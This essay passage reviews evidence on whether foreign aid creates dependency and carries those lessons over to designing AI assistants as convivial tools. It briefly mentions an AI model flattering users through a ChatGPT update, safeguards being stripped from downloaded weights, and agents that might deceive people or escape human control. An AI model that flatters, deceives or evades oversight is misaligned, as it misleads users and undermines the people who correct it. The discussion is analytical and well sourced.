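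### The case for and against

Peter Bauer, an economist at the London School of Economics, began attacking foreign aid in the early 1970s. Brumm, in *Aid, policies, and growth*, quotes his view that aid "promotes dependence on others" and teaches people to expect donors to lift them out of poverty. Bauer also argued that a country with everything it needs to grow except capital can save or borrow the capital, and that aid to a country lacking those other things will be wasted. According to City Journal's *An Undismal Economist*, he also saw a perverse incentive in aid, because the poorer a country stays, the more aid it can claim to need.

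William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, emphasized feedback in *The White Man's Burden* (2006), arguing that aid agencies learn slowly because the people they serve cannot vote them out or switch to another provider. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo went further in *Dead Aid* (2009) and proposed ending most aid to African governments within about five years.

Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist, argued in *The End of Poverty* (2005) that some countries are too poor to save money, so they stay poor unless outsiders pay for clinics, roads and fertilizer. Replying to Moyo in *Aid Ironies*, he pointed to the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and to the international vaccine alliance. He said both were saving millions of lives cheaply.

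Moyo and Sachs were partly talking about different things. Moyo criticized money for governments and set aside emergency relief and charity. Vaccines can save children in the same country where budget support keeps a bad minister in office. Reason's *Foreign Aid Hasn't Worked…And It Never Will* opposes both relief and development aid but distinguishes them, comparing relief to alms for a beggar and development aid to a scholarship. Continued need is a sign of failure when support is meant to make someone self-sufficient, as a scholarship is, but not when it is meant to meet a lasting need, as a disability pension is.

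### Why the growth studies disagree

Economists first tried to settle the dispute by comparing countries. Burnside and Dollar, in *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000), found that aid raised growth in countries with good economic policies. Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004) added more years and countries to the same data and no longer found this effect. Rajan and Subramanian (2008) found no robust effect of aid on growth, either positive or negative.

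Researchers disagree partly because donors send more money to countries in trouble. A drought slows growth and brings in aid in the same year, so the aid looks harmful. Researchers correct for this in different ways, and with only a few dozen countries, the choice of method can change the result. They also disagree about how long aid takes to work, since a road may raise output within three years and a primary school within twenty.

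In *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (2017), Galiani, Knack, Xu and Zou made a cleaner comparison by following 35 countries whose aid fell sharply after their incomes rose above the World Bank's limit for its cheapest loans. They estimated that extra aid worth 1% of national income raised annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. The sample is small, and countries that had just grown fast enough to cross the limit might have slowed down anyway.

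This is mild evidence against Bauer's claim that aid keeps countries poor. It is weak evidence about dependence itself, because a country can grow quickly while donors still pay for all its HIV drugs. Finding out whether help erodes capacity requires looking at the particular ways it might.

### Do people who receive money work less?

The oldest version of the dependency charge, and the easiest to test, is that aid makes people work less. In *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (2017), Banerjee, Hanna, Kreindler and Olken reanalysed seven randomized trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the transfers reduced work.

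Most of those programmes were modest, and people might behave differently if they could count on the money for years. A trial in Kenya tested this. Adults in some villages were to get about 75 cents a day for twelve years, others got the money for two years or as a lump sum, and a hundred villages got nothing. After about two years, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found no overall fall in work, even in villages due ten more years of payments. Recipients did less paid work for others and spent more time on their own businesses.

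The result doesn't hold everywhere. In an American experiment, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group (Vivalt et al., *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). Cash may let a poor Kenyan buy stock for a stall and move to better work, whereas an American with a warehouse job may use it to drop a shift. Working an hour or two less a week is also very different from losing the ability to work.

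### Help with a planned end

The best evidence that help can build capacity comes from programmes designed to end. BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, developed a model in which a very poor family receives an asset such as a cow or some goats, training in how to look after it, a small food allowance, and regular visits from a coach. The support ends after about two years.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested the program with about 10,500 households in six countries (*A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor*, 2015). A year after the help ended, participating households consumed about 5% more than the comparison group. The program didn't work in Honduras, where many families received chickens that fell ill and died. In West Bengal, the gains grew for seven years after families received their animals and were still there after ten.

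The parts seem to depend on each other. In Ghana, researchers gave some families goats without the rest of the programme, and those families had no comparable lasting gain. A grant alone can still help people get started. Groups of young Ugandans who received about $400 each to set up in a trade were earning 38% more than the comparison group after four years. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020) found that the others had caught up after nine years. The money had helped the recipients earn more sooner, without making them dependent or permanently richer.

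### Governments, clinics and shirts

Aid might also weaken a government, because ministers who get their budget from donors have less need to please taxpayers. Bräutigam and Knack (2004) found that African countries with more aid had larger declines in the quality of government, but donors may have been sending more to countries that were already failing. Carnegie and Marinov (2017) avoided this problem by studying changes in aid that depended on the calendar rather than on conditions in the recipient country. Former colonies tend to receive more European aid when their old colonizer holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The extra aid improved human rights and democracy for a few years. These governments may well have been answering to donors, as the critics say, but in this case their citizens benefited from it.

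Another worry is that governments stop paying for what donors will fund. Lu and colleagues (2010), in *The Lancet*, estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government led it to cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that the effect was no longer clear once they removed some doubtful data. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, however, cite figures showing that domestic health spending and the number of health workers grew nearly twice as fast in countries supported by PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme, as in others. PEPFAR chose those countries, though, so its support may not have caused the faster growth.

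The evidence is more worrying where helpers set up services beside local ones. In *Aid Crowd-Out* (2020), Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian studied a charity that recruited health workers in Ugandan villages. People received more care in villages that had no government health worker. In villages that had one, the charity often hired that worker, people received less care overall, and infant deaths seem to have risen. The charity offered the same service in both kinds of village, so no one could have predicted from the service alone which villages it would harm.

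Free goods can put local producers out of business. Moyo imagines a man whose ten employees make 500 mosquito nets a week until a film star's campaign sends 100,000 free ones. Something similar happened with clothes. Frazer (2008) estimated that second-hand clothing from rich countries explains about 40% of the fall in African clothing production between 1981 and 2000. This estimate doesn't count the benefit to African shoppers, who got cheaper clothes.

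The story about nets is less convincing. When Cohen and Dupas (2010) offered bed nets to pregnant women in Kenya, raising the price from nothing to 60 cents cut uptake by 60 percentage points, so most of those women would not have bought from the local net maker anyway. People who got free nets also did not come to expect them. Dupas (2014) found that families who had paid little or nothing for a net were more willing to buy another a year later, apparently because they had learned that it worked.

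Food aid has a worse reputation than the data support. In Ethiopia, households that received food aid appeared to farm less, but Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005) found that the difference disappeared once they controlled for household characteristics. In a Mexican trial, some villages received boxes of food and others received cash. Food prices were about 4% lower in the villages that received food, a small loss for farmers and a small gain for everyone who buys food. Nunn and Qian (2014) found that American food aid increased conflict, but the Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* notes that a 2017 replication found this result fragile.

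### The cuts of 2025: projections

In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid and later dissolved USAID, the agency that had delivered much of it. Other donors were also cutting aid. According to *Financing the transition*, health aid to poorer countries fell by about 21% in one year.

Most of the death tolls in the news are projections. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute in Washington, used a simple one:

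lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

The institute assumed that every $3,457 of health aid and every $17,837 of humanitarian aid saves one life, and that nobody would replace the lost money. Comparing spending in 2025 with 2023 gives about 510,000 deaths, and comparing it with 2024 gives about a million, so changing the baseline year roughly doubles the estimate. The institute calls such estimates guesswork until someone collects better data.

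*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) forecasts 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid from all donors keeps shrinking at its current pace, and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. An earlier study in The Lancet, by a team from the same institutions, had forecast more than 14 million by then from the American cuts alone. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) points out that these forecasts are inconsistent, because the smaller cut has the higher death toll. The earlier study also credited USAID with preventing 92 million deaths in two decades, which is hard to believe, because by Reason's arithmetic that would be 58% of the world's improvement in death rates, after allowing for ageing. Reason also notes that Egypt had fewer deaths in May 2025 than the model implied, but this is weak evidence because it covers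 one month in a country that is far from the poorest.

When people repeat projections, they easily start to state them as facts. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a tracker's estimate that some 332,000 people "have already died", although the estimate came from a model and nobody had counted the deaths.

### The cuts of 2025: observations

HIV programmes have the best records. Honermann and colleagues analysed data from 31,628 PEPFAR-supported sites. Some sites stopped reporting or reported irregularly, so it helps to look separately at the sites that reported every quarter.

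| Change from 2024 to 2025 | All sites | Sites that always reported |
|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | −1% | +0.3% |
| HIV tests | −18% | −6% |
| New diagnoses | −25% | −13% |
| People starting treatment | −24% | −16% |

The first column may overstate the damage, since a clinic can stay open without filing a report. The second may understate it, since the most disrupted clinics are the most likely to stop reporting. Across all sites, a third fewer people started taking drugs that prevent infection, and the programme lost 24% of the health workers who had served patients directly.

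Worldwide, the number of people on treatment still rose by 2.7%, a little below the usual 4%, according to Rigby (2026). UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) puts AIDS-related deaths in 2025 at 570,000, the lowest level in over thirty years, although international HIV funding had fallen by 18%. That total is also partly a model's output, and it doesn't show that the cuts were harmless, because someone who caught HIV in 2025 for lack of a preventive drug would not usually die of it for years.

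ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia who died after cuts to food rations and nutrition programmes, while the American government insists that nobody has died. The report adds that the cuts eliminated the jobs of many people who collected mortality data. The Center for Global Development found that armed conflict rose by about 5% in the more aid-dependent parts of Africa, with roughly 1,000 extra deaths in 2025. Its *Cholera in Africa* counts 3,561 cholera deaths by early July 2025, just as the United States was cancelling water and sanitation projects. But the outbreaks were worst in countries such as Sudan, where war had already driven people into crowded camps, so the timing is weak evidence that the cancellations caused the deaths.

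### What a sudden withdrawal can prove

These countries plainly depended on aid in the everyday sense, since UNAIDS says donors had been paying for more than 90% of the HIV response in many of them. But the damage from withdrawing that aid doesn't by itself show whether aid had eroded an ability they would otherwise have had.

Suppose a district treats 1,000 patients with aid and 300 after the aid stops. If it would now be treating 400 without ever having received aid, aid has reduced its capacity by 100 patients. If it would be treating 50, aid has increased its capacity by 250. The lower figure is more realistic for HIV, because only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking antiretroviral drugs in 2003. Treatment falls by 700 in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't show whether aid increased or reduced the district's own capacity. For the same reason, experiments that remove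 AI need a comparison group that never had it.

After the United States cut aid, Nigeria's lawmakers voted an extra $200 million for health, against a loss of perhaps $500 million in American health aid, and South Africa pledged money to keep patients on treatment. The Financial Express reports that higher domestic spending held the fall in total HIV funding to 6%. So some governments had been able to pay more all along, which supports the suspicion that aid had let them avoid doing so and counts against the idea that it had left them helpless. However, a waiver kept some American money going to treatment, so these governments have not yet had to manage without it.

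Prevention did worse, partly because foreign donors had paid for 80% of it in sub-Saharan Africa, often through community groups outside the state. Many of those groups served gay men and sex workers in countries that criminalize them. Donors bypassed the governments there because those governments would not have helped these people. The groups therefore had little local provision to displace, even though the result resembles the harm from parallel services.

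### What carries over to AI

The trials do not support a general law that help weakens people. The effect depended heavily on the kind of help given. Goats provided with training and coaching produced lasting gains, while goats alone did not. The experiments with students found a similar contrast between an AI assistant that gives hints and one that gives answers.

It also matters who controls the help. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals can easily stop. A woman whose council has put a chatbot between her and her caseworker can't, and neither can a clinic in Malawi whose diagnoses run on a foreign company's model that the company could withdraw or reprice next month. The clinic is in much the same position as the HIV programmes of 2024. It would be safer if its contract included a long notice period, or if it used a downloaded model.

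The Ugandan study suggests asking what help was there before. The signing avatars help at a station without interpreters but can harm patients at a hospital that has dismissed its interpreters. Likewise, an AI tutor adds something in a village with no mathematics teacher but may leave pupils worse off where it replaces a good one. A trial that compared only the pupils' marks with the tutor on and off would not distinguish between these cases. Sometimes, as with the HIV groups, the purpose is to bypass a local institution. A gay teenager whose family would throw him out if he asked them for advice loses no usable source of help by asking an assistant instead.

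### What does not carry over

Most people choose their own AI assistant, and many pay for it. Much of Easterly's complaint therefore doesn't apply, because a user who dislikes the answers can cancel, and the company will notice. Some of it still applies, because customers report whether they are pleased, and people who rated flattering or disempowering conversations with Claude were often very pleased with them. Employees whose firm chose the assistant are more like aid recipients, since someone else chooses and pays for it.

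The argument about ministers and taxpayers doesn't really apply to a private user, who doesn't answer to voters. It could apply to a government funded by taxes on AI companies, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

Aid is also supposed to end. Donors promise to make themselves unnecessary, so if a country still needs them after forty years, that is at least a reason to ask what went wrong. Companies selling AI assistants don't make that promise, so ten years of daily use is not in itself a sign of failure, any more than it is for a washing machine. It would be a sign of failure for a tool sold as a tutor, which is supposed to teach people to manage without it, like the coach who visits a family with a new cow and then stops coming.

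### Dependency as an excuse

The charge of dependency has a bad history, because it gives people who would rather not help a kind-sounding reason to refuse. In the summer of 1846, during the Irish famine, the Treasury official Charles Trevelyan wrote that the only way to stop people from becoming habitually dependent on the government was to end relief operations. The potato crop then failed again, and about a million people died over the course of the famine, which was a far worse harm than dependence on relief would have been.

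One can want people to be independent and still object to abandoning them. The head of UNAIDS, Winnie Byanyima, said in July 2026 that the era of relying on international aid was over. In her foreword to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), she welcomed countries' growing determination to pay for their own programmes, but wrote that this "cannot mean abandoning international solidarity". Even Moyo, who wanted most aid to governments to stop, would have given them years of notice, whereas the American stop-work order came four days after the order freezing aid.

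Fear of dependency can also be an excuse for withholding AI. A health service could refuse to offer patients a chatbot at night because they would come to depend on it, even though they would otherwise get no advice until Monday. A school could take an assistant away from a dyslexic boy to make him more self-reliant, without giving him extra teaching. Anyone who withholds help for this reason should provide the same kind of evidence as someone who defends a hardship as training. They should also say what the person will do instead, and pay for the teaching or practice needed to do without the help. Sachs remarked that rich people seem able to oppose aid for everybody but themselves. Similarly, it is fair to ask whether a headteacher who takes away the boy's assistant uses one to write the boy's school report.

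## Designing assistants as convivial tools

The headteacher could let the dyslexic boy keep an assistant but choose one that reads his drafts aloud and leaves the writing to him. He would still have help and would decide what to do with it. Illich used the word "convivial" for tools that people can use in this way.

### Telephones and motorways

Illich knew that "convivial" suggests tipsy good cheer in English, but he had already used the related Spanish word and wanted to continue that discussion. By "tool" he meant almost anything that people design for a purpose, including brooms, power stations, school curricula and marriage laws. In *Tools for Conviviality* he calls a tool convivial to the extent that it meets these conditions:

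- Anybody can use it easily, without a certificate.
- People can use it as often or as seldom as they like, and nobody has to use it.
- Users choose the purpose and can express their own meaning through it.
- One person's use doesn't stop others from using it equally.

Illich gave the public telephone as an example of a convivial tool. Anyone with a coin could call anyone they liked, to do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what they said. He also counted the post and the typical Mexican market as convivial. Whiki's *Illich 1974*, a page of reading notes, quotes him calling the library at its best the prototype of a convivial tool. He thought the alphabet and the printing press were almost ideal, because nearly anybody could learn to use them for their own purposes.

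A manipulative tool sets its users' purposes or makes its own use compulsory. Illich considered networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems destructive no matter who owned them. People can also spoil a convivial tool by restricting it, for example by legally reserving the dentist's drill for licensed dentists or by designing cars that owners can't repair with pliers and a screwdriver.

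Illich thought a convivial society could keep some tools that failed his test. It could have trains, even though they have to run on tracks and keep to a timetable, along with some schools and perhaps television. He wanted a balance between tools that create demand for themselves and tools that help people pursue their own goals. This is sensible, but it makes the ideal hard to violate, since a company can describe any product as a permitted exception.

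Illich's criteria also allow a great deal of dependence. People who use a telephone to talk to distant friends still can't talk to them without one. The criteria protect people's freedom to use a tool or leave it alone, so anyone worried about lost skills has to consider them separately.

### A matrix with twenty fields

*Convivial Fabrication* (2026) finds that research on human-computer interaction has only occasionally taken up Illich's ideas about conviviality. Outside computing, Lizarralde and Tyl (2017) drew on four industrial cases to turn the threats to conviviality that Illich described into a framework for product designers.

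The most detailed method is a matrix in *Konviviale Technik* (2023) by Andrea Vetter, a German cultural anthropologist. Vetter developed it while studying groups that built composting toilets and cargo bikes and were sympathetic to degrowth, a movement that wants rich countries to produce and consume less. Illich had looked mainly at how people use a tool, but Vetter also considers its materials, its manufacture and the infrastructure it needs. The matrix has 20 fields because Vetter judges each of these four levels on five dimensions.

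In *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, Meyers (2024) filled in the matrix for machine-learning systems that predict when factory machines will need repair. The table gives one pair of opposed terms for each dimension she judged, and some of her findings.

| Dimension | Question | Opposed terms | Finding for the factory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What does it bring about between people? | heteronomy / self-determination | Workers lose control of their data |
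| Access | Who can make or use it, where and how? | abstract / comprehensible | Few people understand the model |
| Adaptability | How independent and linkable is it? | repairable by experts / repairable by skilled people | Workers can't easily change or repair it |
| Bio-interaction | How does it interact with living organisms? | toxic waste / biodegradable | Mining, energy use and electronic waste do damage |
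| Appropriateness | Is the result worth the input in this setting? | | Not judged separately |

A group fills in the matrix by picking one device and discussing each field in turn. In one version, the fields are empty and the group writes in its own concerns. In another, each field contains pairs of opposed terms, and the group decides which term in each pair fits the device better. Vetter suggests filling in one copy for the device as it is and another for the device as the group would like it to be, which makes it easy to see where most work remains. She also tried a scale from −3 to +3 but now advises against it, because it distracted people from the discussion and made the results look more exact than they were.

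An onion-planting machine built by a German farmer illustrates the dimension of appropriateness. One person pushes it along on foot. According to Vetter, it costs a few hundred euros and plants ten times as fast as a person working by hand, while a tractor attachment for the same job would cost many times more.

The fields often conflict. A cargo bike that brings neighbours together may contain metal mined in terrible conditions, and Vetter gives no rule for weighing one against the other. Two groups could agree about every field and still disagree about the bike. She also took her values from the projects she then assessed. She argues that ordinary sustainability criteria would miss what the projects mean to the people in them. That is a good reason for a group to examine its own work with the matrix, but a weaker reason for anyone else to accept the result.

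Meyers doubts whether the matrix suits digital tools. A smartphone counts as "abstract" because it hides its workings behind a screen, and most digital products would fail the same test, so it doesn't help a designer choose between them. She suggests comparing how transparent and explainable they are instead.

### ChatGPT and a model on a laptop

Illich's criteria, together with Vetter's interest in repair and a separate question about skills, suggest five questions about an AI assistant:

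1. Who chooses the purpose?
2. Can people use it seldom without a penalty?
3. Can they inspect and change it?
4. Does its use by some people oblige others to use it?
5. Does it leave them more able?

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers but has also published models that people can download. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, came out in August 2025 and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Question | ChatGPT | gpt-oss-20b on the user's own computer |
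|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the purpose? | Mostly the user, though OpenAI can suggest tasks and show advertisements | The user |
| Can people use it seldom? | Yes, and there is a free version | Yes, once they have a suitable computer |
| Can they inspect and change it? | Only through settings and instructions | They can retrain it and keep any version |
| Does it oblige others? | Depends on employers and institutions | The same |
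| Does it leave them more able? | Depends on how they use it | The same |

Most of the differences concern control. ChatGPT users can give it standing instructions, but they can't stop OpenAI from changing the model. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many people loved, and restored it for paying customers after they protested. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on her laptop avoids that risk and can retrain the model, for example to ask, before it answers, what she has already tried. Being able to inspect the model is of limited use, because she could study its billions of numbers without learning why it gave a particular answer.

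Users give up some accuracy for this control. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, gpt-oss-20b gave false answers to 53% of questions, compared with 36% for o4-mini, which OpenAI then ran on its own servers. The downloaded model is also harder to set up, so ChatGPT better meets Illich's requirement that a tool be easy for anybody to use.

A company can also fix a model for everyone at once if the model runs on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, and reversed it within days. If it had published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people could have kept using the flattering version for years. Users can also remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and the developer can't recall the copies.

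Downloading a model doesn't address the last two questions. In Vetter and Srinivas's interview *Technology, capitalism, and conviviality* (2025), Mario Pansera complains that some people in the degrowth movement think replacing cars with bikes would be enough. Similarly, switching to a downloaded model doesn't change an employer's deadlines, and a pupil who copies his essay from it learns no more than if he had copied it from ChatGPT.

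### Hints, study modes and reminders

Developers can try to preserve users' skills by having the assistant give hints before answers. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI added in July 2025, asks students questions and guides them through problems step by step. Students can turn it off at any time, so it does little to protect those most tempted to copy.

Trials of such designs are encouraging, though few isolate the effect of hints. In the Turkish school experiment, hints prevented the loss that plain GPT-4 caused. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic in class and another with an AI tutor that revealed one step at a time. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor. But the researchers compared the tutor with a class, not with a chatbot that gives answers, so the result doesn't show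 that the hints were responsible.

An AI model can also advise a human helper. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested a model that suggested what a tutor might say next, with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Pupils whose tutors had the model were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. These tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This fits Illich's ideal well, because the child still learns from a person.

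The most relevant experiment with adults is probably *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting, or asking for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

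Hints also take time. Suppose they add three minutes to each of ten questions a day, and the user wants to learn from only two of them. She then spends 30 extra minutes a day, 24 of which are wasted. If the assistant could identify those two questions and give hints only on them, she would spend only six extra minutes.

Liu and colleagues think surface-level changes won't be enough, and want developers to build assistants that support users' long-term ability, as a good mentor does. That would require measuring the ability. An assistant could invite a user to do every tenth exercise alone and compare her results over several months. This would create a record of what she can't do, which her employer might want to see. It could also raise false alarms when an exercise was hard.

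Developers can check for reliance across all their users without testing anyone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The estimate doesn't cover people who aren't emotionally attached to ChatGPT but can no longer write a letter without it.

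Users lose little if a companion app stops trying to prolong use by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye. An offer to draft an email reply also prolongs use, but it is harder to judge, because it may save a busy person ten minutes or lead someone to hand over a reply they would have enjoyed writing. The company would probably lose the most from removing such offers, because people would use the assistant less and advertising income might fall.

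Users can also set limits for themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some smartphone users a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps. The tool reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by about 16% over twelve weeks, even though setting limits was optional.

### What developers say about dependence

Anthropic says the most about dependence in general. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve. They want people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them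 good and not because they feel compelled.

This standard is reasonable but hard to apply. A man who asks for one condolence letter gives Claude little evidence about what he would endorse, and he may not have noticed that he has stopped writing such letters himself. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match their ideals, so the document is evidence of Anthropic's intentions and not of what happens to users.

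The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages model behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. But OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial, and outsiders can't easily check its decisions.

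Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. These rules protect people from a model that won't stop, but they don't prevent dependence. A person who can switch off an assistant at any time may still be unable to do her job without it.

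### Can an assistant refuse to give the answer?

A tenant with an eviction hearing tomorrow needs to know what to say, and would be right to resent an assistant that gave only a hint. Teachers may withhold answers because their pupils have come to learn and the school is accountable for the result. An assistant has no such authority over an adult user, and its developer seldom knows enough about that person to decide which struggles would be good for them.

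But giving people whatever they like best isn't a safe alternative, since users approve of some of the conversations most likely to disempower them. The participants in Buçinca's experiment also disliked the designs that protected them from mistakes. A developer who trains an assistant mainly on ratings will therefore tend to remove useful friction.

The best compromise is probably to let adults choose in advance which skills they want to keep, and give them full answers for everything else. A woman learning Spanish could ask for hints with her Spanish and full answers about her taxes. She makes the choice before she is tired and in a hurry, as smartphone users do when they set their own limits. Some people who would benefit from hints will never choose them, which is a drawback of respecting their choice. Schools can reasonably set hints as the default for children.

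### Tools and agents

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can be convivial as a tool, but not as an agent that reduces human autonomy. They would prioritize specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems. They also cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Safety is part of their reason, since agents might deceive people or escape human control.

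Illich would probably have agreed with them. In a passage that Whiki quotes, he wrote that people need "new tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them". Anthropic wants almost the opposite. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude and its successors might help solve humanity's problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant".

People want agents because agents can work unattended. If a woman caring for her mother gives an insurance claim to an agent, she may gain an hour with her mother. O'Neill and colleagues themselves want AI to take over work that people dislike, such as data entry, and list shorter working hours among their remedies for lost jobs. AI probably could not free much time if someone had to direct every step.

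Whether an assistant is convivial therefore depends on which decisions it makes and whether its user can stop it and take over. The distinction between tools and agents is too crude to capture this. A washing machine works unattended, as an agent does, but its owner decides what to wash and when. An agent that completes an insurance form leaves the carer's important decisions to her. One that decides whether her mother should move to a nursing home does not, even if she agreed months ago to let it decide.

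An agent can also serve its owner well and still break Illich's condition that one person's use of a tool should not restrict another's. Illich complained about computers that kept telephone lines busy and left fewer people able to talk. An agent that rings forty plumbers for quotes has the same effect, and a neighbour with a burst pipe may then need her own agent to get through.

### Small enough to run, too large to make

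The owner of a laptop can use and modify gpt-oss-20b, but she could not have made it, because even a model this small was trained in a large data centre. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. That is about 210,000 hours, or 24 years on a single chip.

Illich approved of bicycles, which need steelworks, so industrial manufacture alone doesn't disqualify a model from being convivial. But a bicycle stays useful for decades, and a village mechanic can keep it running. People who want up-to-date AI depend on someone with a data centre to train a new model, perhaps every year. By Vetter's standards, a downloaded model would do well on some questions about use and badly on manufacture, as Meyers found for the electronics in factory systems.

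Meyers suggests lower energy use, recycled electronics and computing services run by communities. O'Neill and colleagues would turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits and limit the energy or computing power AI can use. Changing the owner alone would not have satisfied Illich. Limits on energy are closer to what he wanted, but they might also keep a useful medical model from the people who need it.

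### Testing an assistant against the ideal

Some proposals for convivial AI are too broad to test directly. *Artificial Intelligence as Convivial Technology* (2019) calls for AI research that enriches people's relations with each other, helps them organize their lives outside the market and supports sustainability. To test an assistant against these aims, a designer would need to turn them into specific results that it could fail to achieve.

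Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense. They work on dementia care. Britain has nearly a million people with dementia and would need about 25,000 case officers if each looked after 40 patients. AI could do some of this work, but Calvo and Peters worry that patients might become more isolated if human carers withdrew. They praise a set of Amazon Alexa exercises that helped people with early dementia and their carers practise mindfulness together, because the designers meant to improve the relationship between patient and carer.

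For measurement, Calvo and Peters suggest questionnaires from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. Autonomy here means acting willingly, so a man who happily lets an assistant write all his letters could score high on autonomy, though Illich would have called him dependent. The questionnaires also record only what individuals report about themselves, so Calvo and Peters want researchers to study couples, families and communities as well.

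A designer who wants to show that an assistant for families caring for someone with dementia is convivial could recruit 60 clinics and randomly assign each to offer its families the new assistant, an ordinary chatbot or only the usual human help. Before the trial, each carer would write down what they wanted, such as more sleep or less time on benefit forms, and which tasks they wanted to learn to do alone.

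After six months, independent researchers would check whether the carers had got what they wanted, then take the assistants away for two weeks, with human help available in an emergency. They would test each carer only on tasks that carer had chosen to learn, since someone who never wanted to learn to fill in benefit forms loses nothing she values if she still can't. They would also ask patients and other relatives how the care had gone, and measure how long families without an assistant waited to speak to a nurse.

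The designer should set the pass marks in advance. The assistant might have to match the ordinary chatbot on the carers' own goals, beat it on the skills they chose to learn, and keep other families waiting no longer than they would in clinics with only human help. Researchers should count carers who gave up on the assistant as part of its group, because an assistant that people abandon for a more obliging chatbot hasn't protected them. A pass would apply only to that version and that use. A clinic that had downloaded the weights could keep using the same version for years, but a company running the assistant on its own servers might replace the model before the researchers published their results.
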